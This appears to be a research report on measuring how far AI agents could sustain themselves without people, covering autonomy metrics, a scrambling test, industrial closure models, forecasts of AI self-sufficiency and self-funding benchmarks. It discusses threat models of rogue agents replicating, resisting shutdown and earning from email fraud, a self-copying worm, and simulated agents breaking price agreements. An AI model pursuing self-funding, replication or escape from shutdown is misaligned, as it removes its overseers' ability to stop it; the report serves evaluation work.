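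*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* uses a stricter rule for groups of species in simulated ecosystems. A group counts as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and if adding anything else makes the prediction worse. This rule gives a definite boundary only if the measure used can fall when the group gets too big.

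*Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) points out that two exact copies have the same content, so no information-theoretic property of that content can tell them apart. The paper instead distinguishes individuals by intervening on them. For software, an evaluator could edit one copy's notes and check whether another copy's behavior changes. If it does, the two are sharing information and may not be fully independent.

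### Simulated agents and real logs

*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) compared many of these measures on 97 simulated agents. Each agent had a tiny neural network that had evolved to follow a path, with at most four internal units between its sensors and motors. In the easiest version of the task, the signals for "turn left" and "turn right" never changed. In the two harder versions, they changed from trial to trial, so it helped an agent to work out what each signal currently meant and remember it. All 97 agents could complete every path, so Albantakis could compare networks that did the same job in different ways.

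*A* was close to 0 bits in the easy version of the task and about 1 bit in the harder ones when measured against the last four sensor readings. It hardly varied between agents on the same version, even though their networks differed a lot. Albantakis thinks the bit was probably the remembered meaning of the signals. If so, *A* mostly reflected what the task required. This fits with *Autonomy*, a later report by Bertschinger (2009), which found that measured autonomy was closely related to memory.

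A causal version of *A* sets the network to every possible state instead of waiting for states to occur. It varied considerably between agents on the same task, and its correlation with the ordinary version was 0.70. Two agents that behave identically can therefore differ in causal autonomy, and an evaluator with only a log would miss the difference. None of the agents had to maintain itself, so the comparison gives no evidence about which measure best predicts survival.

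Albantakis also warns that *A* may measure only random noise if the analyst includes enough of the environment's history. This is a particular problem for language-model agents because, if an agent always picks its most likely output, its starting prompt and later inputs determine what it does. Given that whole history, *A* is zero for every such agent, including one that pays for its own servers. If the agent picks its outputs with some randomness, *A* measures that randomness.

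Real logs are also far more complicated than a network with four internal units. If an evaluator records 20 yes-or-no facts about an agent every minute for 30 days, the log will contain 43,200 records, but there are about a million possible states (2²⁰). Most of the states in the log will occur only once, so each will appear to fully determine the next. Even if the 20 facts were coin tosses, calculating *A*\* from the observed frequencies would give about 15 bits, when the true value is 0. If the record of the environment is equally detailed, *A* will instead be too low, coming out near zero for almost any agent.

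An evaluator can check for false autonomy by shuffling the order of the agent's states and repeating the calculation, because any *A*\* that remains must be an error. Recording only a few variables also helps, although it makes the choice of variables matter more. For now, prediction measures are probably best used to compare versions of one agent, with the same variables, boundary and time step. For example, G-autonomy could help an evaluator see whether an operator's budget instructions had less effect on a new version's spending than on the old one's.

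### The scrambling test

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that it needs to keep existing. To measure it, they scramble the correlations between the system and its environment and see how much this reduces the system's ability to survive.

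They give three informal examples. If we swap rocks between fields, they won't crumble any sooner. If we moved a hurricane to another stretch of warm ocean, it would be in much the same condition an hour later. But a bird that has hidden its food for the winter is more likely to die if we move it to a strange forest, because its memory no longer matches where the food is. A candle flame is like the hurricane, since it would burn just as well in another room. The test therefore separates the flame from the bird. The timer's perfect score on *A* suggests that a prediction measure might not separate them.

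The formula for the value of the information is

Δ*V* = *V*(*p*) − *V*(*p̂*)

where *p* is the distribution of the system's states at a chosen time τ in ordinary runs, *p̂* is the same distribution in scrambled runs, and *V* is viability, a measure of how far the system still exists. If *x* is the system's starting state and *y* is the environment's, scrambling replaces their joint probability *p*(*x*, *y*) with *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*). Each starting state is as common as before, but the system's state no longer carries any information about the environment's.

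Kolchinsky and Wolpert mainly use negative entropy for *V*, so a system counts as more viable when its state is less uncertain. This makes some sense for a bacterium, because only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of its atoms would be alive. The measure would work badly for software, because a switched-off server stays in one very predictable state and would look extremely viable. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also allow *V* to be the probability that the system is in a "viability set", the set of states that count as surviving, and this is a better choice for an agent.

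#### An agent that must pay for a server

Suppose an agent has to keep a server paid for, and its records contain the payment date, its account details and a list of customers. The evaluators decide in advance that the agent has survived if it is still running on a paid-up server on day 30. They build many test environments with different dates, accounts and customers, and randomly choose half of the agents to start with the correct records. They shuffle the records among the other agents, so that each has a complete and plausible set that was written for a randomly chosen environment. If 80% of the first group and 30% of the second survive, then

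Δ*V* = 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50

or 50 percentage points. With 100 agents in each group, the margin of error is about 12 points either way at the usual 95% level. With 20 in each group, it is about 27 points.

Because the evaluators assigned the records at random, the drop is good evidence that accurate records helped the agents survive for 30 days in these environments. It doesn't show that the agents were intelligent, since a short script that reads a payment date from a file might show the same drop. It also doesn't show that the agents gathered the information themselves, because the evaluators wrote the records. Both groups had customers and a willing cloud company, so the result doesn't show that the agents could do without people. Nobody tried to shut down the agents in either group, so the result isn't evidence about whether people could stop them.

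Some of the drop may come from harm caused by the false records, as when an agent sends its money to the wrong account. The evaluators could measure this harm by adding a third group with blank records.

A small drop is harder to interpret. The timer program would show no drop because it uses no information about its surroundings. But an agent that detected the errors in its records and looked up the right payment date would also show a small drop, even though it would be better at surviving than an agent that relied on its records. Kolchinsky and Wolpert address this with a second version of the test, which scrambles the information that flows in from the environment during the run. They measure that flow with transfer entropy, which for a single time step has the same formula as *nC*. In the server example, the evaluators would keep sending the agent bills and bank balances from other environments.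 If an agent survives with scrambled records but not with scrambled bills and balances, it probably sustains itself by checking its surroundings.

#### Which information matters

Partial scrambling can show how much of the information is useful. Kolchinsky and Wolpert simulated an agent that starts in the middle of five locations in a row and knows which one has food. That is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat food that is one location away, so it doesn't need to distinguish between the three middle locations. Scrambling only that distinction leaves about 1.37 bits and doesn't affect survival, so about 60% of the agent's original information was useful.

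Evaluators could do something similar with the server agent by scrambling only the payment dates, then only the account details, and so on. They should also try combinations, because if the payment date is in both the agent's notes and an old email, scrambling only one of them may not impair the agent.

The result still depends on the evaluators' choices. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that the analyst chooses the viability function, the boundary and the timescale. Suppose the agent moves to a cheaper server in the second week and lets the first one lapse. It has died if survival means that the original server is paid for, but not if it means that a copy is running somewhere. Evaluators could make the drop look larger or smaller by choosing the definition after seeing the results, so they should write it down before the first run.

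The scrambling test is the easiest of these measures for evaluators to use now to study survival. They only need to edit files and count survivors, not estimate probabilities for a million states. The test is probably most useful for finding out what information an agent's survival depends on. For instance, if shuffling the account details causes most of the drop in survival, then changing those details could be an easy way to stop the agent, provided that it can't find out the new ones.

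## Industrial self-sufficiency: how much of its own supply AI produces

An agent with perfect records of its accounts and customers would still stop if its chips wore out and nobody made more. To judge whether a system could replace such things itself, economists describe an economy as a network of industries that use up each other's products, and work out whether the network makes at least as much of each product as it consumes.

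### Von Neumann's growing economy

John von Neumann, who developed the theory of self-reproducing machines, also published a model of an expanding economy in 1937. It has a list of goods and a list of processes. Running process *j* once uses up *a*ᵢⱼ units of good *i* and produces *b*ᵢⱼ units of it. A plan sets the number of times to run each process, *x*ⱼ. The economy can grow by a factor of α each period if, for every good *i*,

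Σⱼ *b*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ ≥ α Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

so that the output of each good is at least α times the amount used up. The growth factor is the largest α that any plan can achieve. An economy with a growth factor above 1 can expand, and one with a growth factor below 1 runs down.

The inequality has to hold for every good, so the scarcest good sets the growth factor. If labour counts as a good and no process produces it, any economy that needs labour has a growth factor of zero. Von Neumann avoided this by assuming that workers were available in any number and counting their food and other necessities among the inputs. That was reasonable for a human economy, but it hides how far production depends on human labour, which is what an evaluator of AI most needs to know.

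In 1949 David Hawkins and Herbert Simon published a simpler test for economies in which each industry makes one good by one fixed recipe. The recipes form a matrix *A*, where *a*ᵢⱼ is now the amount of good *i* used up in making one unit of good *j*. If *I* is the identity matrix, the industries can produce a surplus of every good when the determinants of the top-left blocks of *I* − *A*, from the smallest block to the whole matrix, are all positive. With two goods, this means that

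1 − *a*₁₁ > 0 and (1 − *a*₁₁)(1 − *a*₂₂) > *a*₁₂*a*₂₁

Neither industry can use up more of its own product than it makes, and what the two have left after their own use must outweigh what they take from each other. Equivalently, the largest eigenvalue of *A*, written λ, must be below 1. Making some mix of outputs then uses up only λ times that mix, and the growth factor is 1/λ. The test for net production in autocatalytic networks has the same form, but the growth factor also measures how fast the network could expand.

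### A two-sector example

Suppose an economy has two sectors. The computing sector runs AI models, and the machinery sector covers everything physical, including chip factories, power stations and robots.

| Used up in making | One unit of computing | One unit of machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Machinery | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Human labour | None | Some |

If people supply the labour, we can leave it out of the matrix. The eigenvalues are then 0.7 and 0.1, the solutions of λ² − 0.8λ + 0.07 = 0. The best plan makes two units of machinery for every unit of computing. It uses up 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.7 units of computing and 0.4 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.4 units of machinery, or 70% of the output of each. The network can therefore grow by a factor of 1/0.7 per period, or about 43%.

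If the workers left and nothing replaced them, the machinery sector would stop, but the eigenvalue would still be 0.7 because the matrix does not include labour. A high growth factor is therefore no evidence that a sector can run without people unless the calculation includes their work.

Now suppose AI takes over the workers' jobs, which uses extra computing. Let *c* be the total computing that goes into one unit of machinery. Each unit of computing needs 0.4 units of machinery. The machinery sector uses half of what it makes, so it must make 0.8 units to deliver 0.4, which takes 0.8*c* units of computing. The computing sector has 0.7 of each unit left after its own use. The network can therefore produce a surplus only if 0.8*c* is less than 0.7, or *c* is below 0.875.

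| Computing used per unit of machinery | Largest eigenvalue | Fastest growth per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (people supply the labour) | 0.70 | +43% |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | +17% |
| 0.875 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1.0 | 1.04 | −4% |

The original recipe already used 0.2 units of computing per unit of machinery, so the network can grow only if the AI replaces all the labour in that unit with less than 0.675 extra units of computing. At 0.875 in total, the network can replace what it uses up but has nothing left for growth. An AI that could do every job in the economy might still fail this test if it used too much computing to do them.

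### NASA's lunar factory

NASA studied a much more detailed version of this problem in 1980. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), self-replication was attractive because it promised faster production. An earlier NASA working group had estimated that 100 tons of ordinary machinery on the Moon would take 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells, while machinery that could also copy itself would take less than 20 years. The leaders of the 1980 study had informally decided to avoid full self-replication because they considered it too controversial, but NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, insisted that they include it.

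The resulting report, *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), describes a 100-ton "seed" that would make another 100 tons of its own components each year. It divides closure into three requirements:

- **Matter closure:** the factory can process and shape all the materials that it is made of.
- **Energy closure:** it can generate enough power, in the right form, to build itself.
- **Information closure:** it can direct and control every step of the construction.

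A factory that people on Earth operate by remote control could have the first two without information closure. The report also distinguishes whether a factory can make every part from whether it can make enough of them, and make them fast enough. RAF sets cover only whether it can make every part.

The report's condition for parts is much like Hawkins and Simon's. Suppose making each kind of part requires adding, on average, *r* new kinds to the factory. Making those requires *r*² more, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the total converges to 1/(1 − *r*) kinds of part for each original one, and a finite factory can make all its own parts. If *r* is 1 or more, the list never ends. At an average of 0.9, the factory would need ten kinds of part for each one in the original design.

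The report's best-known figure is that a space factory could reach 90–96% matter closure, with Earth supplying the remaining 4–10%. These imports, which engineers called "vitamin parts", would include light items that are hard to make, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. But the percentages come from earlier studies of factories that made particular products rather than copies of themselves, so they are weak evidence about self-replicating factories.

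The team also did its own calculation of how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to get the chemical elements it needs. If an element makes up a fraction *O* of the product and a fraction *I* of the soil, and the factory extracts a fraction *E* of the element in the soil, each kilogram of product needs *O*/(*EI*) kilograms of soil. The element that requires the most soil sets the total, as long as the factory can extract all the elements from the same soil.

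| Product | Elements needed | Soil per kg of product for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| The lunar factory as designed | 18 | 45 kg |
| Average non-fuel materials used in the US in 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| A broader estimate of US industrial materials | 84 | 2,984 kg |

All three passed 90% closure with only 2 to 14 kg of soil. The last few per cent would take so much more to produce that the team thought importing them might be better. That makes sense for NASA, which could send supplies by rocket, but an AI industry with no people left would have nowhere to import from.

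These percentages are shares of mass, which can hide a serious shortage. Lunar soil contains about 14.4 parts per million of copper, and the team assumed that a factory could extract 93% of it. A machine that was 0.1% copper would need about 75 kg of soil per kilogram of machine. A factory that processed only 14 kg would get less than a fifth of the copper it needed, so if the copper was for wiring, about four machines in five would have none. The factory would still be 99.9% closed by mass if it had enough of everything else.

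Freitas and Merkle thought full closure was possible in theory. They quote the engineer George Friedman, who pointed out that American factories as a group must be able to make more factories, because that is where the existing ones came from. Critics replied that this system includes people, who have to reproduce for it to continue. Freitas and Merkle answered that medicine might one day stop people from ageing, and that a factory system which builds all its own structure is self-replicating even if people control it. That definition is legitimate, but it also makes the existing economy self-replicating, so it can't help evaluators decide when AI no longer needs people.

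They also cite computer viruses as proof that information closure is possible. Viruses direct their own copying, but copying a file on a working computer requires far less control than running a mine or a chip factory.

Friedman noted that making a few ounces of microchips takes many tons of equipment, which is why chips were at the top of everyone's list of vitamin parts. Freitas and Merkle estimate that the equipment weighs about 35,000 times as much as the chips it produces. They expected molecular manufacturing to avoid this problem, because their proposed robotic arm would weigh only about 50 times as much as each of its parts. Importing chips was an easy choice for the lunar factory because they weigh so little. But an AI industry needs chips more than any other component, so a design that reached 96% closure by leaving them out would be almost useless as a route to independence.

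The report concluded that complete closure was achievable in principle, but NASA's new leadership chose not to fund the work. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that AI would need to maintain itself, from self-repair to spare parts, and estimates that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century without human help. That estimate deserves little weight because it came from asking chatbots to rate the difficulty of each technology from one to five.

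### If every human died

In January 2026, Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed a test that doesn't depend on percentages. Under this test, an AI population is completely self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes its chips, the industries that make and power them, and the robots that maintain those industries.

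At first such a population could grow by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips, but from the start it would also have to repair power stations and replace worn-out hardware. Later it would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, make new chips and build data centres for them. It would also have to cope with shortages, pollution from its own factories and rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. This is considerably harder than keeping one factory running, because production methods that work now may stop working as materials run out.

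The test depends on what people have built, as well as on how capable AI is. An AI that could run power stations would fail if people had never given it the robots to do so. Cotra considers this an advantage, since she expects companies to automate their production quickly once they can. She thinks a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

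The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks this is far too early. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, he put the chance of self-sufficiency within 20 years at less than 10%. His median forecast was 50 years, and he gave a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

#### Hands and repair

Some of the gap comes from a disagreement about robots. Manufacturers already build humanoid robots by the thousand, but they can't do much useful work. Cotra thinks their main limitation is their software. If so, better AI would make the existing bodies useful, and the growth in production would be a reasonable basis for a forecast. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, especially the hands. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it.

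Lee's argument about repair seems stronger. A human body can work for decades, whereas a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory. In the two-sector example, frequent repairs would increase the machinery used up in making machinery. If making a unit of machinery takes 0.5 units of computing, the economy can grow only while making that unit also takes less than about 0.71 units of machinery, compared with 0.5 in the original recipe. Clumsy hands matter less in this calculation because engineers can design around them. Lee suggests that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if machines had bigger knobs.

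His evidence from past forecasts is mixed. Six years before the debate, he wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company that made them had since grown a lot, but its robots were still not everywhere, even though the hardware needed no major breakthrough. The example shows that a working robot can spread slowly when profits are low. It is less informative about chip factories, where demand is enormous and companies have much more reason to pay for automation.

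#### Tacit knowledge

Lee also asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production, because so much of the knowledge is unwritten. For example, thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

Cotra answered that companies would have a financial reason to train AI on those jobs before the workers disappeared, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest through textbooks and trial and error. The first argument is convincing for the most valuable jobs, but an economy also depends on many minor suppliers that nobody has much incentive to automate. For those, she relies on general-purpose robots that can learn unfamiliar tasks, so her forecast depends heavily on how quickly such robots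 improve.

#### How many people would still be needed

Cotra and Lee came closer to agreement on a weaker milestone, in which AI makes the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces do the physical work it can't. Lee thought this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency. Cotra found it plausible that millions of robots could do most of the work with only thousands of people. Lee thought it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining tasks are scattered around the world. For example, a mine in Chile that needs a person for 1% of its work still needs someone in Chile.

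Cotra guesses that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people. She would like someone to map the whole production process and track how that number changes. This would be more informative than another forecast of when it will reach zero. Whoever tracks the number would also have to report the size of the AI population those people sustain, since a small group of copies needs fewer chips than today's industry produces.

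### Measuring what people contribute

The human-input share is the fraction of a process's steps or inputs that people still supply. Most available figures are about writing software, and they vary widely depending on what companies count.

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. At Google, AI's share of new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. But Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*.

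These figures are compatible, because a person can steer a change without writing any of it. An engineer who describes a fault, lets an AI write 200 lines and then rejects half of them has written no code but was essential to the result. DeepMind's measure is closer to what an evaluator needs, but the other 12% of changes may have been mostly routine, and people may have chosen the project those changes belonged to.

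AI work can depend heavily on a small human contribution. In an Anthropic study, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. They designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of a measured performance gap, compared with about 23% for two human researchers working for a week. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, which took a tiny share of the total hours, but the agents would have had nothing to work on without them.

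A removal test withdraws one input and records whether the process continues, so evaluators don't have to decide how much each contribution counts. Cotra uses this approach in a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She calls AI "adequate" in a sector if it could produce anything at all there without people. AI reaches "parity" when removing it would slow the sector more than removing the people would, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed the sector up.

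Machines can do most of a job without being adequate, meaning able to do it without people. Removing all farm machinery would probably cut harvests by well over 90%, but removing all the farmers would cut them by 100%. Cotra thinks AI agents left to do AI research alone would probably get stuck within weeks, although she wouldn't be totally shocked if they were already adequate. Companies have little reason to test this, because they would have to stop their researchers from working while AI was still worse than they were.

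Factories have long had low human-input shares. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a Japanese plan for a factory in which ten people would replace about 750, leaving 1.3% of the original workforce. They also describe a plant where robots were to make other robots, with about 100 supervisors in its first year. Such plants need far fewer workers for a given output, but this doesn't show that they could run without any.

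### AI research is a different loop

Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help, and says this hasn't happened yet. The term can also have a weaker meaning. In The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu calls recursive self-improvement a major factor in DeepMind's recent progress, but the article describes AI helping scientists build better models.

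In either version, AI improves AI in a loop that produces designs and software, whereas self-maintenance requires an industry to replace the physical things it uses up. AI could do all the research at a company whose chips, electricity and buildings still came from human workers. Conversely, an automated industry could keep making the same chips and running the same model without improving either.

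If AI research halved the computing needed in both sectors of the two-sector example while people still supplied the labour, the largest eigenvalue would fall from 0.70 to 0.59, and the fastest possible growth would rise from 43% to 69% per period. But the machinery sector would still stop as soon as its workers left.

Research could nevertheless bring industrial self-sufficiency closer. Cotra expects automated research to produce AI that learns physical skills from much less data, after which the main task would be to build enough robots. Anthropic also expects robotics to follow, but notes that chip production, electricity or the time people need to review AI's work could hold back progress. If AI does 90% of a job instantly and people do the other 10% at their usual speed, the job gets done only ten times as fast. An evaluator should record the research and industrial loops separately,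 because a fall in the human share of coding is evidence about how fast models might improve, but only indirect evidence about whether AI could replace a power station.

### What the measures miss

An evaluator could in principle measure both the human-input share and the growth factor. Statistical agencies publish tables of what each industry buys from the others, but these mostly record money, which can understate the importance of a cheap component that a factory can't run without. The evaluator would also need figures for physical quantities and for the work people do at each step, and an estimate of the computing and machinery needed to replace that work. Nobody has observed most of those replacements, so any growth factor for an industry without people would be very uncertain.

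The Hawkins–Simon test also assumes fixed recipes. People designed today's factories for human workers and supervisors, and an AI industry might redesign them or use different materials. Von Neumann's model can include several processes for making the same good, and an analyst can solve it for the best combination, but only among the processes listed. As with RAF sets, a negative result therefore means only that the listed recipes wouldn't be enough.

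Both tests compare what an industry produces with what it uses up, and ignore its existing stocks. If every human died, the AI would inherit warehouses of spare parts and a huge number of idle computers. An economy that shrank by 4% per period would take about 17 periods to halve, and stocks could sustain it for longer. The AI might use that time to find a better production method.

The human-input share can be low even when a few of the inputs people supply are irreplaceable. Suppose an industry needs 10,000 kinds of input and AI supplies all but ten. The human-input share is 0.1%, but if one of those ten is a chemical that every chip factory needs, production stops when the stock runs out. If all ten have easy substitutes, the industry may already be independent. Evaluators should therefore also report how long stocks of each irreplaceable input would last.

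Full self-sufficiency is a reasonable threshold for judging whether AI could survive human extinction, but it comes far too late to serve as a warning about software that runs on existing infrastructure. Cotra calls it a late milestone and thinks AI could plausibly take control while still depending on people for physical work. A botnet of household TV boxes could reach a million homes while the human-input share for its hardware remained 100%, because every box would have come from a factory run by people.

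## Self-funding: when an agent's earnings cover its costs

An agent that can pay for chips and electricity doesn't have to make its own. METR's 2023 threshold and OpenAI's original "critical" level both required a model to make a profit. At minimum, an agent must break even, meaning that its expected income covers the full cost of running it.

### The condition and the four levels

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, list the costs that expected revenue has to cover:

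E[*R*] ≥ *C*(inference) + *C*(tools) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries)

Here E[*R*] is the agent's expected revenue over a chosen period, such as a week, and each *C* is a cost over the same period. Tools include paid software and other companies' models, cloud means rented computers and storage, and transactions means payment fees. The cost of retries is easy to forget, but an agent that needs ten attempts to win a $20 job has to pay for all ten.

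Qu and colleagues place this condition at level 2 of a four-level scale of independence.

| Level | What the agent can do | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks, using accounts and computing power that a sponsor provides | The sponsor ends the process or cancels its credentials |
| 2. Self-funding | Hold money, buy services and break even | Someone shuts down its one machine or account, however much money it has |
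| 3. Replicating | Rent new machines, move its keys and memory to them and continue there | It loses copies faster than it adds them |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also test and install changes to its own strategies, tools and code | No single organisation could easily stop it |

Real agents don't have to reach these levels in order. Guan and colleagues' worm copied itself and worked out new attacks without earning anything, so it had much of what levels 3 and 4 require but not level 2. The full definition of a self-sovereign agent also includes resistance to shutdown, as does OpenAI's 2025 description of ARA. Level 2 is more useful to an evaluator than the full definition because it covers only funding.

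### Why breaking even on average is not enough

Suppose an agent's daily surplus averages $2 but has a standard deviation of $20, because it wins a job on some days and only pays bills on others. If it starts with $100, a run of bad days could empty its account. A standard approximation for the probability that this ever happens is

*P*(ruin) ≈ exp(−2*mx*/*s*²)

where *m* is the average daily surplus, *x* is the reserve and *s*² is the variance of the daily surplus. In this case 2 × 2 × 100/400 = 1, and exp(−1) is about 37%. With a reserve of $500, the probability is exp(−5), or about 0.7%.

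The larger reserve helps so much because the probabilities multiply. To lose $500, the agent's balance has to fall by $100, then by another $100, and so on five times. Each fall has a 37% chance of ever happening, so the chance of all five is 0.37⁵, or about 0.7%. Much of the risk comes early. Of such agents starting with $100, about 20% would go broke within 30 days, and nearly all of the 37% that ever go broke would do so within a year.

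The formula assumes that the average surplus is positive, that daily results are independent, and that the average and variance never change. It also assumes that the balance moves continuously and that the agent saves its whole surplus. Real agents would break some of these assumptions. A ban from a platform ends many days of income at once, which makes ruin more likely than the formula predicts. But an agent that switches to a cheaper model when its money runs low could last longer.

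An agent that only just meets Qu and colleagues' condition has an average surplus of zero, so it is certain to run out of money eventually unless someone gives it more.

A profitable agent that never lets its savings grow will also go broke eventually. Suppose the agent in the example keeps at most $500 and spends anything above that on copies. It would last around 20 years on average. If it kept at most $100, it would probably last only a month or two. The same would happen if a developer took the surplus as profit. Qu and colleagues expect early agents to share a wallet with their developer or pay the developer a kind of tax, because developers would then benefit from the agents' work.

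### Earnings from freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can do work that people have paid for. Its 240 projects, collected from freelancers, include architectural plans, animations and data analysis. The average project took a professional 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, and the median cost was $200. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's.

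In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the latest scores: 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

The index also measures "dollars earned", valuing each accepted project at what the human professional charged. Manus earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991 by this measure, and running an AI on a project cost $2.34 on average, according to Neurohive's *Remote Labor Index*. Manus, the best agent, earned about $7 per project attempted, so on paper it was already profitable in 2025. But it failed 39 projects out of 40, and clients would soon stop hiring a freelancer with that record.

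Newer agents succeed more often but can cost much more. The table compares the spending limit for each project with the average income per attempt if clients paid only for accepted work. One income column uses the mean project price and the other uses the median, because Manus mostly succeeded on cheaper projects.

| Agent | Projects completed | Income per attempt at $632.60 a project | Income per attempt at $200 a project | Spending limit |
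|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | $16 | $5 | $30 |
| Opus 4.8 (July 2026) | 8.3% | $53 | $17 | $50 |
| Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.8% | $100 | $32 | $150 |

Most projects finish below the limit, so these agents may do better than the table suggests. On the same assumptions, Fable 5.2 would earn $261 per attempt at the higher price, enough to cover a $150 budget, but only $83 at the lower one. Both are prices for human work, and they would probably fall if many agents competed for it.

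An agent could waste less money if it knew which of its results a client would reject. The Center for AI Safety found that AI is poor at judging this. The center's automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%.

Evaluators also supply every brief, so the agent never has to find a client, agree a price or collect payment. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* explicitly excludes direct client interaction. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that such tasks are so self-contained that a high score doesn't imply AI could do a whole digital job. The newest models still have trouble with ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks at the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for employees.

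### Earnings from running a business

Running a business, unlike completing a freelance project, requires an agent to manage money for months. *Vending-Bench* (2025) tests this with a simulated vending machine. Each step is simple, but early agents often got worse as the simulation went on. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version adds hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and refund requests, and scores each model by its average final bank balance across five separate one-year simulations.

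In August 2026, three models ran competing vending machines in a simulation. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That is about $31 per simulated day. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and then sold below it, so an agent's income in such a market depends partly on how other agents behave.

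Agents may also have to compete with ordinary software. *AutoVend* (2026) put agents in charge of 20 simulated machines with a shared warehouse, where every restocking visit cost money. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple set of stock-control rules. Such rules cost almost nothing to run, so an agent selling stock control would have to charge very little or do the job much better.

In 2025, Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs tried the same kind of business with real customers, letting Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Anthropic reported that the shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and didn't take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

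Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models and better tools had largely eliminated loss-making weeks at its AI-run shop by December. One of the most useful changes was making the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. But Anthropic doesn't state whether it subtracted the cost of running the models from the profits. That cost could matter a lot for such a small shop, especially as the shopkeeper and a second agent acting as its chief executive sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". People still stocked the shelves, approved every purchase and rescued the agents from bad deals.

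Less friendly customers can quickly use up an agent's reserve. When a newspaper's staff tested the system, the agent started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Futurism says these purchases drove it into financial ruin. The ruin formula would not have predicted this, because the customers were deliberately trying to make the agent lose money.

### Agents told to pay their own way

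Some owners have told an agent to cover its own costs, and their informal accounts mostly describe failure. In *How an AI Agent Is Bootstrapping a SaaS*, klaud-0x describes an agent with a $110 monthly subscription that built and launched a set of research tools but had no revenue. It could accept cryptocurrency but couldn't pass the identity check for a payment service, join a freelance platform or open a bank account. Another agent won two online competitions for paid work but earned only $1.11 in a month, while its server cost about $10 a day. Unlike the agents in the Remote Labor Index, it found the work itself, though people had posted all of it.

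A few agents have taken in more. Qu and colleagues cite one that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. Another took in $880 in a week from selling collections of prompts, and its owner used the money to buy it a computer. Both figures are revenue before computing costs, and one good week is weak evidence of lasting income.

The largest sums have come from cryptocurrency. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and wallet, acquired over a million dollars in cryptocurrency, which would cover its running costs many times over. Most of this came from tokens that people sent it and speculators then bid up. Qu and colleagues note that most agents of this kind rely on issuing such tokens, so a change in one platform's rules could end their income.

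No well-documented agent seems to have covered all its running costs in 2025 or 2026 by selling work it found for itself. That may change soon, since models are improving fast and an agent needs only one profitable niche. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent needn't be profitable all the time if it can save enough in good periods.

### What a large population could earn

In November 2024 METR estimated how much a population of rogue agents could earn from business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals impersonate a colleague or supplier to trick a firm into sending them money. It calculated that agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took 5% of that market. The estimate does not include the probability that agents could take that share from human criminals and keep it once banks responded.

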